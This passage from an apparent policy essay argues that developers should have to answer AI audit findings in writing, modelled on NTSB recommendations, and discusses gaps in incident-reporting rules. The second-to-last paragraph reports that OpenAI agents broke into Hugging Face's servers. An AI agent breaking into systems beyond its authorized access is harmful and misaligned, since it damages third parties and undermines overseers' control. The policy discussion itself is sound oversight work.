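These rules rely on legal powers that AI evaluators lack. METR can't order Anthropic to change a model. If Anthropic leaves a finding unanswered, METR can at most publish it, and only if their agreement allows. Older industries also often have agreed limits that inspectors can measure a violation against, whereas an AI developer may dispute in good faith whether a jailbreak found in a laboratory would help a real attacker.

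A rule could still require AI developers to respond to audit findings before anyone agrees on what counts as safe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the US secretary of transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, and may refuse it with reasons. An AI developer under a similar rule could reply that a finding was mistaken, and the evaluator and the public could then examine its argument.

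Existing rules on AI incidents don't reliably lead to an independent investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, gives the example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The investigation that followed was voluntary and left important questions unanswered.

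A requirement to answer serious findings would also make developers disclose any fault they had repaired without telling anyone, and the evaluator could then retest it. Developers who object that describing a repair helps attackers get around it could give the details confidentially to the evaluator or a regulator, and publish only the date, the affected versions and whether the retest succeeded.
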